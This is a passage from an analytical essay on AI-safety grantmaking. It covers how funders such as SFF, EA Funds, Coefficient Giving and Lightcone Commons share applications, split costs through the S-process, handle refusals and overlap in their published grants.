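| Gates Foundation | Any information the applicant provides | Reviewers, consultants, partners and co-funders | No; applicants should "assume that nothing will be kept confidential" |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has shared applications for years. In its *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2*, it told applicants that it might show their materials to other interested funders. Applicants had to agree to this when they used a later form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which SFF has since replaced. They could choose whether to let reviewers tell others that they had applied, how much they had asked for, and what scores or written comments they received. But SFF warned that some reviewers might look more favourably on applicants who gave these permissions,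 so an organisation short of money may not feel free to refuse.

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, has sometimes sent other funders its opinion along with an application. According to *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think*, it might refer an applicant who wanted a very large grant to other funders "along with our evaluation". This saves the other funders time but makes their judgement less independent.

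None of these terms requires a funder to share anything. A funder may have permission to share hundreds of applications but share very few. The Long-Term Future Fund is the exception. Its managers say that they sent Lightcone Commons almost all of the applications they had permission to share, and that those applicants did not need to apply again.

### EA Funds and Open Philanthropy move apart

In 2023 Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which had been sharing staff and advice, decided to share less. EA Funds spends donations from the public through several funds. These have included the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave mostly to AI safety in its last few years, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had supplied a large part of both funds' budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. The two funds' chairs,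 Asya Bergal and Max Daniel, also worked for Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, their supervisor there, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds.

These ties made it easier to avoid duplicate grants, because the chairs could know what both organisations were considering. They also made it more likely that applicants rejected by Open Philanthropy would face the same opinions at EA Funds. One long-time donor said the two funds had looked like a "slush fund" for friends, but later added that this impression might be out of date.

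After the collapse of FTX's charitable fund, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh (2023) hoped that the separation would bring in more perspectives, make smaller projects less reliant on a single funder, and leave people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and a mistake by either organisation would do less harm to the other.

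Both chairs agreed to step down, and Parikh arranged to meet instead with a board member who didn't work for Open Philanthropy. The new policy only partly separated the two organisations, since ordinary fund managers could still work for both.

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Zabel said the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the funds and liked them. It therefore excluded donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. She thought matching those donors could have made the funds more dependent on the existing large funders. She also said the money for the match would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's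 other grants in the same area, a loss that the k − 1 in the earlier calculation represents.

Parikh expected the public to give the Long-Term Future Fund about $120,000 a month. The match would turn that into $360,000, but he thought the fund could use $1 million a month well. By 21 December, donors had used up the fund's whole match by giving $1.75 million, more than twice what he had forecast for the full six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had by then claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match.

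Some time after May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, worth $5,026,513 in total. The grants may have been the matching money, since one full match and one partly used match would cost about that much, so they don't necessarily mean that the old dependence continued.

The episode is good evidence that funders see a drawback in being too close to one another. The existing arrangement gave Open Philanthropy's staff an unusually good view of a smaller funder's work. They still proposed some of the steps themselves, giving up part of that view to get a more independent second opinion.

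### The gaps that the Long-Term Future Fund filled

Funders can also divide up a field by publishing what they will and won't support. The Long-Term Future Fund regularly described its work as filling gaps left by larger funders, usually while asking for donations. Late in 2024 its staff argued that most large funders had minimum grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions. Other funders accepted applications only at certain times of year or avoided anything controversial. That left early-career researchers and unusual small projects with few places to apply. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked the fund for money.

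Its staff also warned against expecting another funder to fill a gap. In January 2022 there had been serious talk of closing the fund and leaving its work to a different organisation, but nearly three years later many of the proposed replacements still did not exist.

The managers closed the fund in 2026, partly because several others now made many small grants for technical research, policy, career changes and fieldbuilding. They also preferred other work, and had found some of their favourite grants legally awkward to make from inside a charity. EA Funds started a successor straight away. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000 and very few above $300,000.

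That fits well with the preferences of Coefficient Giving, which said in its AI governance call that other funders should ideally support projects costing less than $200,000 a year, though it would still consider one that others had rejected. Neither announcement shows that the two agreed on these sizes, and they didn't need to, since each could read the other's published criteria.

The people at the new fund may know more than just the criteria. Lowe Lundin, who runs it, used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and Parikh advises him. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the old fund, started Lightcone Commons. Grantmakers who change jobs take what they know about past applicants with them, and the permissions on an application form do little to control that.

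### Double funding and repeated assessment

There is little testimony about outright double funding. An adviser to wealthy donors has written that two grantmakers sometimes give large sums to the same organisation without meaning to, and that avoiding this takes effort from both. He named no organisation and gave no amounts, so readers can't check whether the second grant was really a duplicate. His own fund is in global health, and he may not have had AI safety in mind. He runs a small grantmaker and wants donors to support more of them. Double funding is an argument against having more grantmakers, so his admission is more credible.

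The same adviser recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This time his account serves his own interest, since it supports his case for more large funders. It is still plausible, because an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder would be foolish not to ask. Asking may help when a group drops a bad plan because it expects an experienced grantmaker to object, but it does harm when the group drops a good plan without showing it to anyone.

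*Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* describes a better-documented case of repeated assessment. An applicant to the EA Infrastructure Fund had also applied to Open Philanthropy, and both said yes, though to different amounts or different parts of the work. The two funders then agreed who would pay for what, which avoided a duplicate grant, but each had already reached its own decision on the application. The writer was not sure that this was "meant to happen", so the funders probably had no standard procedure for it. The writer advised applicants to tell each funder about every other funder they had approached.

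Applicants repeat work too. Coefficient suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form for its AI governance call, and expected successful applicants to need another two to six hours for the full proposal. SFF warned users of its old charity form that they might need several sittings. SFF asked for an organisation chart, a list of salaries, a budget and an account of other fundraising, much of which another funder would also want. A few extra hours matter little to an organisation seeking $1 million but are a burden for someone who wants $20,000 and applies to five funders.

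No published survey or interview study of AI-safety funders or their grantees seems to cover how often funders share information. The available accounts come from a handful of people, mostly grantmakers or advisers. Grantees have said very little in public under their own names, perhaps because they expect to apply to the same funders again.

### The case for keeping some things confidential

If funders showed each other everything in their files, they could avoid more repeated work, but they would learn less from the people they consult. A researcher may tell one trusted grantmaker that a lab director treats staff badly. If the researcher expects ten funders to read the comment, including some that fund the researcher's own work, they will probably soften it or say nothing, which would leave all ten with worse information than the one grantmaker would have had.

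Some applicants also have good reasons for privacy. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* explains that EA Funds once published a report on every grant but later let grantees opt out. If EA Funds was uncomfortable using donors' money for a private grant, it might ask the applicant's permission to forward the application to private donors or other large funders. The Transformative AI Fund plans to leave sensitive grants out of its public database and include them only in its totals. This protects the grantee, but another funder that checks the database will not find the grant and could pay for the same work. The only practical way to prevent this is for funders to talk privately about these grants.

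News of a rejection is the riskiest information to share, and it can spread even if funders never talk to each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's old application form asked which funders had turned applicants down, whether any past supporter had withdrawn, and why applicants thought they had failed elsewhere. Applicants often had to guess, because funders seldom explain their rejections. Coefficient, for instance, planned to give no feedback on most first-stage applications to its AI governance call. The next funder may therefore learn of a rejection without learning the reason.

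An unexplained rejection is weak evidence that a proposal is harmful. Suppose a funder receives 950 good proposals and 50 harmful ones, and approves 60 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the harmful ones (the invented rates used earlier to discuss the unilateralist's curse). It will reject 380 good proposals and 45 harmful ones, so 89 per cent of the proposals it rejects will be good. A second funder that treats those rejections as final will approve none of the 425, while one that reviews them all afresh with the same approval rates will approve 228 good proposals and four or five harmful ones.

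Whether other funders should hear about a rejection can depend on the reason for it. A funder may say no because it has no staff free to investigate, or because the project falls outside its remit, and neither reason should deter other funders. If it said no because the applicant had falsified accounts, every other funder ought to know. Grantmakers could therefore warn each other about evidence of serious misconduct, ideally after the applicant has had a chance to answer it, and keep ordinary rejections to themselves.

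SFF's current rules are fairly close to this for ordinary cases. It can show an application to other funders without asking again, but it promises not to share its materials or evaluations more widely without the applicant's permission. A funder that receives only the application has to do its own assessment, which takes time but gives another chance to a good project that SFF misjudged.

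## Shared grant platforms and how they split the cost

On a shared grant platform, several people judge the same applications and software combines their judgements into one set of grants, whereas funders who forward applications to one another each decide alone what to pay. SFF has combined judgements this way since 2019, using the S-process. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a version of the S-process to any large donor and adds a rule for splitting the cost.

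### How the S-process works

"S-Process" is short for "Simulation Process", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Participants can change their inputs and see how that would change where the money goes.

An organisation applies through a form that SFF accepts all year round. The form also serves as a request for a speculation grant, which one person can approve before the full evaluation. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses these approvers, known as speculators. In its guide to the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) told applicants that most organisations receive this money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months.

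A speculation grant also guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application in the next round. Over 95 per cent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. An evaluator can add an application that no speculator backed, which SFF calls whitelisting, but this rarely happens. Speculators therefore choose most of the applications the evaluators see, although an applicant needs to convince only one speculator.

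Each evaluator then writes a marginal value function for every organisation they want to support. This curve gives the value of each further dollar, given what the organisation already has, which a score out of ten could not do. For example, an evaluator might think that a lab's first $100,000 is extremely valuable because it keeps the lab open, and that its third $100,000 would only pay for nicer offices.

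The software uses these curves to spend the money in turns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that each person, on their turn, gives to whichever opportunity they value most at that point. Suppose two evaluators, Ines and Omar, have $200,000 each and spend it $100,000 at a time. The table lists what each thinks the next $100,000 is worth.

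| Where the next $100,000 goes | Value to Ines | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, first $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Lab, second $100,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Institute, first $100,000 | 4 | 9 |
| Institute, second $100,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Fellowship, first $100,000 | 7 | 2 |

Ines goes first and gives to the lab, then Omar gives to the institute. On her second turn, Ines gives to the fellowship. Omar would have liked to fund the lab, but Ines has already covered its most valuable needs, so another $100,000 there is worth only 4 to him. He gives the institute a second $100,000 instead, which is worth 5. If they had worked separately, Omar would have given that money to the lab, and both would have thought the result worse.

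The fellowship gets its money even though Omar hardly values it, because a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. This helps unusual projects that a committee would vote down. It also leaves the process open to the unilateralist's curse, so it matters that the evaluators read each other's notes, argue and adjust their curves before the software makes its final calculation.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's account of its second round in 2023, the grant amounts were based on numbers that both funders and evaluators entered. A funder draws a curve for each evaluator to show how much it trusts that evaluator with a further dollar, and can make final adjustments to the grants.

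In the example, Ines alone paid for the lab, although Omar liked it too. That hardly matters when both are spending Tallinn's money. If they had different donors, Ines's donor might feel that Omar's donor had benefited from the lab without paying for it.

### The 2026 Main Round

In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024 and 2025, and the largest of several in 2023.

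Moskovitz seems to have joined late. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) named only Tallinn and estimated that the main round would distribute $14–28 million. Most of that was for a general track with six evaluators. Two smaller tracks, with three evaluators each, covered using AI to strengthen freedom and to empower disadvantaged people.

Moskovitz's money appears to have come on top of Tallinn's. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the previous year's total as $34.92 million, very close to what Tallinn gave in 2026, so Moskovitz accounts for the whole increase. Tallinn might have given more as the only donor, since Mowshowitz thought the opportunities were much better this year and wanted his choices to get vastly more money. But Tallinn's share alone exceeded the top of the published estimate, so it seems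 unlikely that Moskovitz's money displaced much of his.

Some of the money goes to causes other than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted about $29 million for AI out of $34.33 million, with about $2.5 million for biosecurity and the rest for other causes, including fertility and forecasting. At the same proportions, AI's share of the 2026 round would be roughly $53 million, although a second donor could have changed the mix.

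The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has underestimated the size of its grant rounds for years. Every round it announced from the second half of 2022 to the end of 2024 exceeded its estimate. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21 million for the first half of 2023 against an estimate of $10 million, and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round against an estimate of $5–15 million. Published plans help other funders only if they are roughly right. A donor who relied on the 2026 estimate when setting money aside to fill the gaps would have expected less than half of what SFF went on to recommend.

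SFF also shares some of its evaluators' work after a round ends. In 2025 it published recommendations for grants beyond the amount Tallinn was willing to pay for, so that other donors could fund them. A marginal value function suits this purpose because it also estimates the value of funding beyond the first donor's budget.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He and his team helped build the S-process software, which SFF and a shorter-lived programme called Lightspeed Grants have used to distribute over $100 million. Habryka (2026) announced the new platform in *Lightcone Commons* and invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Funders don't have to commit money in advance, and they can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before deciding whether to give.

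Each funder and evaluator enters a funding order, a list of where money should go first and where it should go next once the first choice has enough. This works much like a set of marginal value functions. Funders can list evaluators as well as projects. A donor might give through an evaluator named Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, then give through both until their recommendations are only as good as Carol's.

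Delegation can save donors a lot of time. Habryka suggests allowing about 50 hours to choose projects directly, 10 hours to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and as little as two or three hours for a donor who already has an evaluator they trust. But if five donors all delegate to the same evaluator, they get only one opinion of each project.

The platform's evaluators also overlap with SFF's. The seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round include Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also lists both as evaluators. An organisation that fails to convince them on one platform will probably struggle to convince them on the other.

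By default, every funder and evaluator can see an evaluator's funding order. Evaluators can keep their written assessments private, show them to selected people, or open them to all funders and evaluators, with the option of including the platform's observers and people who make quick grants. Habryka encourages openness because donors are more likely to trust an evaluator whose reasoning they can read. He also expects more evaluators to restrict access as the number of funders grows. Applicants have less control over who sees their applications. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page, funders, evaluators and people who make quick grants can all see an application by default and may share it.

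Those quick grants replace speculation grants. A funder can give a trusted person a budget to spend without waiting for the round. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget, so the project isn't paid twice for the same work. The person can keep giving if the round also funds their choices, but otherwise runs out of money unless a funder tops up the budget. This gives people a reason to back projects they think the evaluators will like, which makes an early grant less of an independent opinion.

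Donors pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 2 per cent going to the evaluators and 3 per cent to the platform, though large donors pay less. If the $20 million that Habryka expected had all gone through the seven confirmed evaluators at the full rate, they would have earned an average of about $57,000 each. He tells new evaluators to expect at least 60 hours' work in their first round. The fee should attract capable people who would not evaluate grants without pay, but it can also reward evaluators who persuade donors with inaccurate evaluations.

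At the end of a round, each funder locks in an amount and a funding order. If one of them changes either, all the others may respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own list of grants. If the changes keep repeating without agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Once their commitments are locked in, funders have two months to send the money. Any that don't can never take part again, and Habryka will try to find someone to replace them. The threat of exclusion gives funders some reason to pay without a contract, as long as they want to use the platform again.

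To encourage others to give, Tallinn made his first pledge, of $10 million, conditional on other funders contributing $10 million between them. The other tentative pledges that Habryka listed added up to about $14.3 million, including roughly $5 million from Moskovitz and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. At those amounts, the other funders would have fallen short of $10 million if Moskovitz had withdrawn, but they could still have reached it if any other single donor had.

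In July Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. By mid-November Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the grants were decided, and Manifund puts the round at about $45 million.

### Splitting a bill and dodging it

When two funders want to support the same project on Lightcone Commons, they split the amount they both want it to receive in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose funder A has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while funder B has $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. Both want the project to receive the first $100,000, so A pays two-thirds of it ($66,667) and B pays one-third ($33,333). Only B wants it to receive the remaining $50,000, so B pays all of that, bringing B's total to $83,333.

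The rule ends the usual haggling over how to split a shared cost, but A can still save money by hiding what it wants. The table shows some of the possibilities.

| What the funders do | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| A claims to want only $30,000 for the project | $20,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| A brings only $1 million to the round | $16,667 | $133,333 | $150,000 |
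| A leaves the project out of its order | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| A leaves it out, and B refuses to pay more than before | $0 | $83,333 | $83,333 |

By leaving the project out, A gets everything it wanted and has another $66,667 to spend on projects that B doesn't care about, which is the giver's dilemma again. Hiding its interest is risky if A doesn't know B's plans, because the project may get nothing. If A thinks the first $100,000 would do twice as much good there as elsewhere, it loses the equivalent of $100,000 whenever B doesn't fund the project. A should then hide its interest only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that B will pay. But A can be much surer than that, because the platform lets funders simulate how they and others would split the cost of each project.

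The designers don't claim that the rule fully prevents this. Lightcone Commons calls it "not a perfect algorithm" but good enough. Mowshowitz replies that people can game the system to some extent, "but not without it being obvious you are doing so". The simulations that show A what B plans also show B that A has dropped out, and B can still change its own order before the round closes.

How obvious the gaming is depends on what B already knows about A. If A's list omits a project that A funded last year, or that an evaluator A follows ranks near the top, B will notice. A new donor could leave out a project it was interested in without anyone knowing. An established funder may also have changed its mind for good reasons, which would look the same to B.

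Mowshowitz puts more weight on the habits of SFF's participants, whom he credits with agreeing not to game the process and shutting out those who try. That works well in a small group that meets every year, but it could be harder to maintain if many donors from AI companies arrive at once, as he expects when staff can sell their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since gone public.

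The behavior in the row where A brings only $1 million is harder to police, because A doesn't have to lie. The rule counts only the money in the round, so a funder that makes most of its grants elsewhere pays a small share of every joint project, whatever its reasons. Under the pledges announced in July, Tallinn would have paid twice as much as Moskovitz towards a project they both wanted. Yet Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, was expecting to give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, many times what Tallinn gave through SFF. If they split costs in proportion to all their giving to the field, Moskovitz would pay nearly all of the cost of each joint project.

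There may be good reasons not to do that. A large donor that had to pay almost everything would gain little by joining, and smaller donors would lose the independence that comes with paying a real share. But the platform calls its rule "fair", which here means fair among the sums that people choose to bring.

Matching can further obscure how funders split the cost. SFF treats matching pledges as a separate kind of grant, while Lightcone Commons lets evaluators judge whether a match makes a project better value. A commenter under Habryka's announcement said it would be odd if a grant from Coefficient Giving counted as outside money to match Moskovitz's own gift on the platform. Habryka replied that he didn't expect many people to ask for matching grants but could pay them out in matching amounts.

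### One pool of applications

Lightcone Commons imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai to save applicants from filling in repeated forms. Applicants can edit the imported version, and evaluators can recommend an organisation that never applied. The application has four required parts, covering the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details.

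The platform can also include other funders' themed programmes, such as the Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors. People who apply through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page also enter the standard round automatically, so one form reaches both that fund and the platform's other funders.

Grantmaking.ai makes applications even more widely available, through a public database of projects seeking money. Its backers argue that donors and applicants will duplicate less work if everyone can consult the same entries. Its $1 million round drew 581 applications and funded 33, or fewer than 6 per cent. If it spent the full amount, the average grant was about $30,000.

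The value of such a database depends largely on whether other funders use it to support the other 548 applicants. If each of them spent three hours on the form, they spent more than 1,600 hours in total and received no money. That effort isn't wasted if another funder reads the same entry and funds the project, and the link to Lightcone Commons makes this more likely. But because entries are public, applicants will leave out anything they would tell a grantmaker only in confidence, such as an unannounced partnership or their team's weaknesses, so a serious funder will still need to ask further questions.

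When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Other funders had already begun to make the kind of small grants it made. In July, Habryka listed about $2 million from the fund for the first round, and about the same from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Caleb Parikh also runs.

A shared platform suits a fund that is winding down. The platform's evaluators could already read the applications, so the fund didn't need to keep its own team to assess them. Parikh was one of those evaluators and could apply what he knew about past applicants. The fund would also pay less for projects that Tallinn wanted to support too. If the fund had a budget of $2 million and Tallinn had $10 million, splitting the cost in proportion to their budgets would leave the fund paying about 17 cents of each dollar.

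The choice involved a conflict of interest, because Habryka was one of the fund's managers and his organisation charges the platform fee, which at the full rate would be about $60,000 on $2 million. The closure also removed a separate decision-maker, which the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, partly replaces. Money that might have backed a project everyone else had rejected is now mostly granted based on the judgement of evaluators whom other donors also use.

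### Too many applications

SFF's evaluators had over 200 applications to consider in 2026, even after the speculators had filtered them. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep track of so many applications at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down".

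The nine-minute figure is an average. In the comments under Habryka's announcement, a participant familiar with SFF's process explained that evaluators must skim every application but need not evaluate them all, and that at least one person looks into each application properly. Mowshowitz complained partly about the skimming, since the rules made him return to every application several times for little benefit.

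The evaluators still have very little time for the amount of money involved. If the 12 evaluators had each worked 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 an hour between them. Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move about $17,000 an hour. Even if SFF's evaluators had all worked three times as long as expected, they would have had less than a third as much time per dollar as that grantmaker. The comparison is a little unfair to SFF, because speculators and staff had already done some of the checking and many of the applicants were familiar from earlier years.

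Some evaluators had helped bring in the applications. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), one of the six evaluators on the general track, urged his audience to apply as soon as possible. Scott Alexander, also an evaluator, advertised the round to his readers in *Open Thread 428*. Wider advertising should turn up good projects that insiders don't know about, but each extra application leaves evaluators less time for the others.

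Mowshowitz accepts as valid the specific criticisms of the SFF process in a post by someone named Zack. He remains positive overall, and thinks that better software and more use of AI could solve much of the problem. SFF's staff had added several AI tools during the year, including one that suggests improvements to evaluators' notes, based on seven features of the notes that had proved most useful in the past.

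Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore whole subjects. Mowshowitz plans to skip anything outside his own areas, and Habryka doesn't require evaluators to attend meetings. This gives them more time for projects they understand, but nobody may closely read a project in an unpopular field, which an SFF evaluator would at least have skimmed.

Before the evaluators start, Lightcone's staff give every application several ratings of one to five stars. One commenter asked whether this would steer money towards whatever the staff liked, and it easily could. An evaluator with 200 applications and little time will probably start with the five-star ones and may never read a good application that the staff misjudged. Evaluators could reduce this effect by reading a random sample of the low-rated applications, or by hiding the stars until they had formed their own view.

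### The right to refuse a grant

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company that helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rounds and arrange its grants, reserves the right to decline grants that the evaluators recommend. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it arranges. It is most likely to decline one when it believes the risks of harm outweigh the benefits.

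In 2026 the company set up a panel of outside organisations to advise it on disputed cases. It invited groups it had worked with or recommended for funding, and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each group could give a positive or negative opinion on a grant, or abstain, and add comments. The company then decided which grants to arrange.

A dispute arose because SFC first told speculators and evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It now says the panel was only ever advisory. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, has taken responsibility for the error, which the company attributes to confusion among its staff about the panel's purpose. That explanation is believable for a new body, but it would worry an evaluator who had spent weeks on a recommendation. The company still makes the final decision whatever the panel advises, so the correction changes who can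 stop a grant but doesn't make grants harder to stop.

Four of the panel's nine members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. These groups know the field well, and SFC particularly wanted advice from organisations active in the same area as the proposed grant. But they may also compete with the applicant for staff, attention and money. FAR.AI, for example, has received support from SFF. A negative opinion could come from real knowledge of a danger or from rivalry, and applicants can't respond to it because they don't see it.

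SFC usually tells speculators and evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave each opinion. This protects small organisations that want to warn about powerful ones. It doesn't protect members from the funders, and several members may depend on them. Evaluators also learn less from a count than from reasons, since several negative opinions may rest on the same rumour.

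Lightcone Commons has no mechanism for one funder or evaluator to block another's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share the costs of whatever they agree on. He can refuse to make a payment through the platform's own non-profit and company, but the funder can then send the money directly. He also selects most of the evaluators and can remove a funder in a deadlock, so the platform's staff still have considerable influence.

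Lightcone's rule is better for ordinary fellowships and research projects, but the case for letting someone stop a grant is strong when the work could spread dangerous knowledge. SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult its panel more often if AI causes more disruption.

SFC's refusals may have less effect in future, however. Tallinn and Moskovitz have put money into both platforms, and an evaluator on Lightcone Commons can recommend any organisation in the world. If SFC turns down a grant as too dangerous, either donor could still fund the same project through Lightcone Commons a few weeks later. SFC's objection would then help only if the donors knew about it and the reasons for it.

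## What grant records show about overlap

Most AI-safety funders publish at least some of their grants, so anyone can look for organisations that several of them support. But without recipients' budgets, these records rarely show whether two funders paid for the same costs.

### What each list contains

Coefficient Giving has a searchable list of grants, and each grant's page usually includes a sentence or two about its purpose. SFF publishes the results of each round, including the name of any charity that receives the money on a grantee's behalf. Manifund's pages give more detail, showing who gave to each project, how much and often why.

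The AI Safety Fund publishes the least about its grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 grantees chosen from over 100 proposals. It says they received more than $5 million in total but doesn't give individual grant amounts.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Yes | Usually | Month | A title, often with a short description |
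| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, with any charity that handles the money | Yes | Year of the round | "General support", sometimes of a named project |
| Manifund | Yes | Each donation | Time elapsed, such as "almost 3 years ago" | Project description and donors' comments |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes | Total for the group | Date of the announcement | Project title |

Some recipients publish lists too. *Our Funding*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the funder and month of every donation of $70,000 or more to the group. Such a list is useful for checking a funder's records, but few organisations seem to keep one.

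### Looking up eleven grantees

At least five of the 11 AI Safety Fund grantees share a name with a grantee of Coefficient, SFF or both. The table lists the matching grants.

| Grantee | AI Safety Fund project | Other funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents | Coefficient | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs |
| Apollo Research | As above | Coefficient | $2,178,700 | General support |
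| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Coefficient | $28,675,000 | Larger research team, fellowships and a governance team, over three years |
| FAR.AI | As above | SFF | $919,000 | General support |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Coefficient | $37,000 | Improvements to AI benchmarks |
| SecureBio | As above | Coefficient | $18,548 | Dashboard of AI's biological capabilities |
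| SecureBio | As above | SFF | $754,000 | General support |
| University of Illinois | Cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers | Coefficient | $615,000 | Cryptographic proofs for AI audits |
| University of Toronto | Sanctions in groups of AI agents | SFF | $101,000 | General support of a language-processing group |

The SFF amounts are from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The grants to SecureBio and Illinois appear in Open Philanthropy's grants list, which dates from before it was renamed Coefficient. Open Philanthropy announced Apollo's start-up money in 2023 and followed it with the larger grant described in *Apollo Research General Support*. The FAR.AI figure is from a copy of Coefficient's record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*.

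SFF's 2025 list doesn't include the other six grantees: the California Institute of Technology, the Institute for Decentralized AI, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights. Coefficient may have funded some of them, so five is a minimum. Longterm Wiki counts 2,625 Coefficient grants across all causes, and a search by organisation can easily miss one. For example, Coefficient lists a $680,000 grant for research on AI benchmarks under Daniel Kang, apparently the Illinois computer scientist, without mentioning his university.

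The two universities may not be shared grantees in any useful sense, because a large university can have dozens of laboratories whose members never discuss their funding with each other. Illinois received money for two quite different projects. At Toronto, SFF supported one research group, and the AI Safety Fund didn't name who is running its project there in its announcement.

That leaves Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio. Other funders already supported all three, which is unsurprising because a fund looking for AI safety researchers has few organisations to choose from.

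The possible waste is also small. The average AI Safety Fund grant in this group was about $450,000, so if all five grants had been complete duplicates, they would have wasted roughly $2.3 million, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025. Any serious duplication would have to be among the large philanthropic grants.

### Why a shared grantee is not a duplicate grant

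SFF and Coefficient support many of the same organisations. In February 2025 Coefficient gave GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, $2,995,207 in general support. SFF recommended $756,000 for it later that year, also as general support. The two entries have the same recipient, year and stated purpose, which is as close to a duplicate as these lists can show.

However, $696,000 of SFF's money was a matching pledge, which paid GovAI 25 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere. To collect the full amount, GovAI needed to raise about $2.8 million from other donors by the end of September 2026. FAR.AI had a similar pledge of $719,000 and needed to raise about $2.9 million. Each pledge made up most of SFF's support for that organization.

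Across the 2025 round, matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, so more than a quarter of the money depended on someone else supporting the same organisation. A search for shared grantees would flag many of these organisations because they had raised money from others, as SFF had asked them to.

Apollo's early fundraising shows how details of a group's existing funding can settle the question. While Apollo was raising money on Manifund, someone asked how much it already had. After checking with its largest funders, Apollo answered that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 in SFF speculation grants. This would pay its current team for about a year but wouldn't cover all the new staff Apollo thought it could take on. Apollo has since withdrawn at least $339,000 from its Manifund account.

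If Apollo's account was right, those later gifts paid for growth and didn't duplicate the earlier grants. Donors had to trust Apollo's own view of how many people it could usefully hire, but they knew what the existing money would buy, which they couldn't have learned from a list of Apollo's grants.

To prove that a grant is a duplicate, a reader needs the recipient's budget, the period of each grant and the costs it covers. Suppose Harbour Lab, the invented research group from earlier, has grown and now needs $5 million for the year, including $400,000 for one project. Foundation A gives $4.8 million in general support and Foundation B gives $400,000 for the project. The lab has $200,000 more than it needs, so half of B's grant duplicates A's funding.

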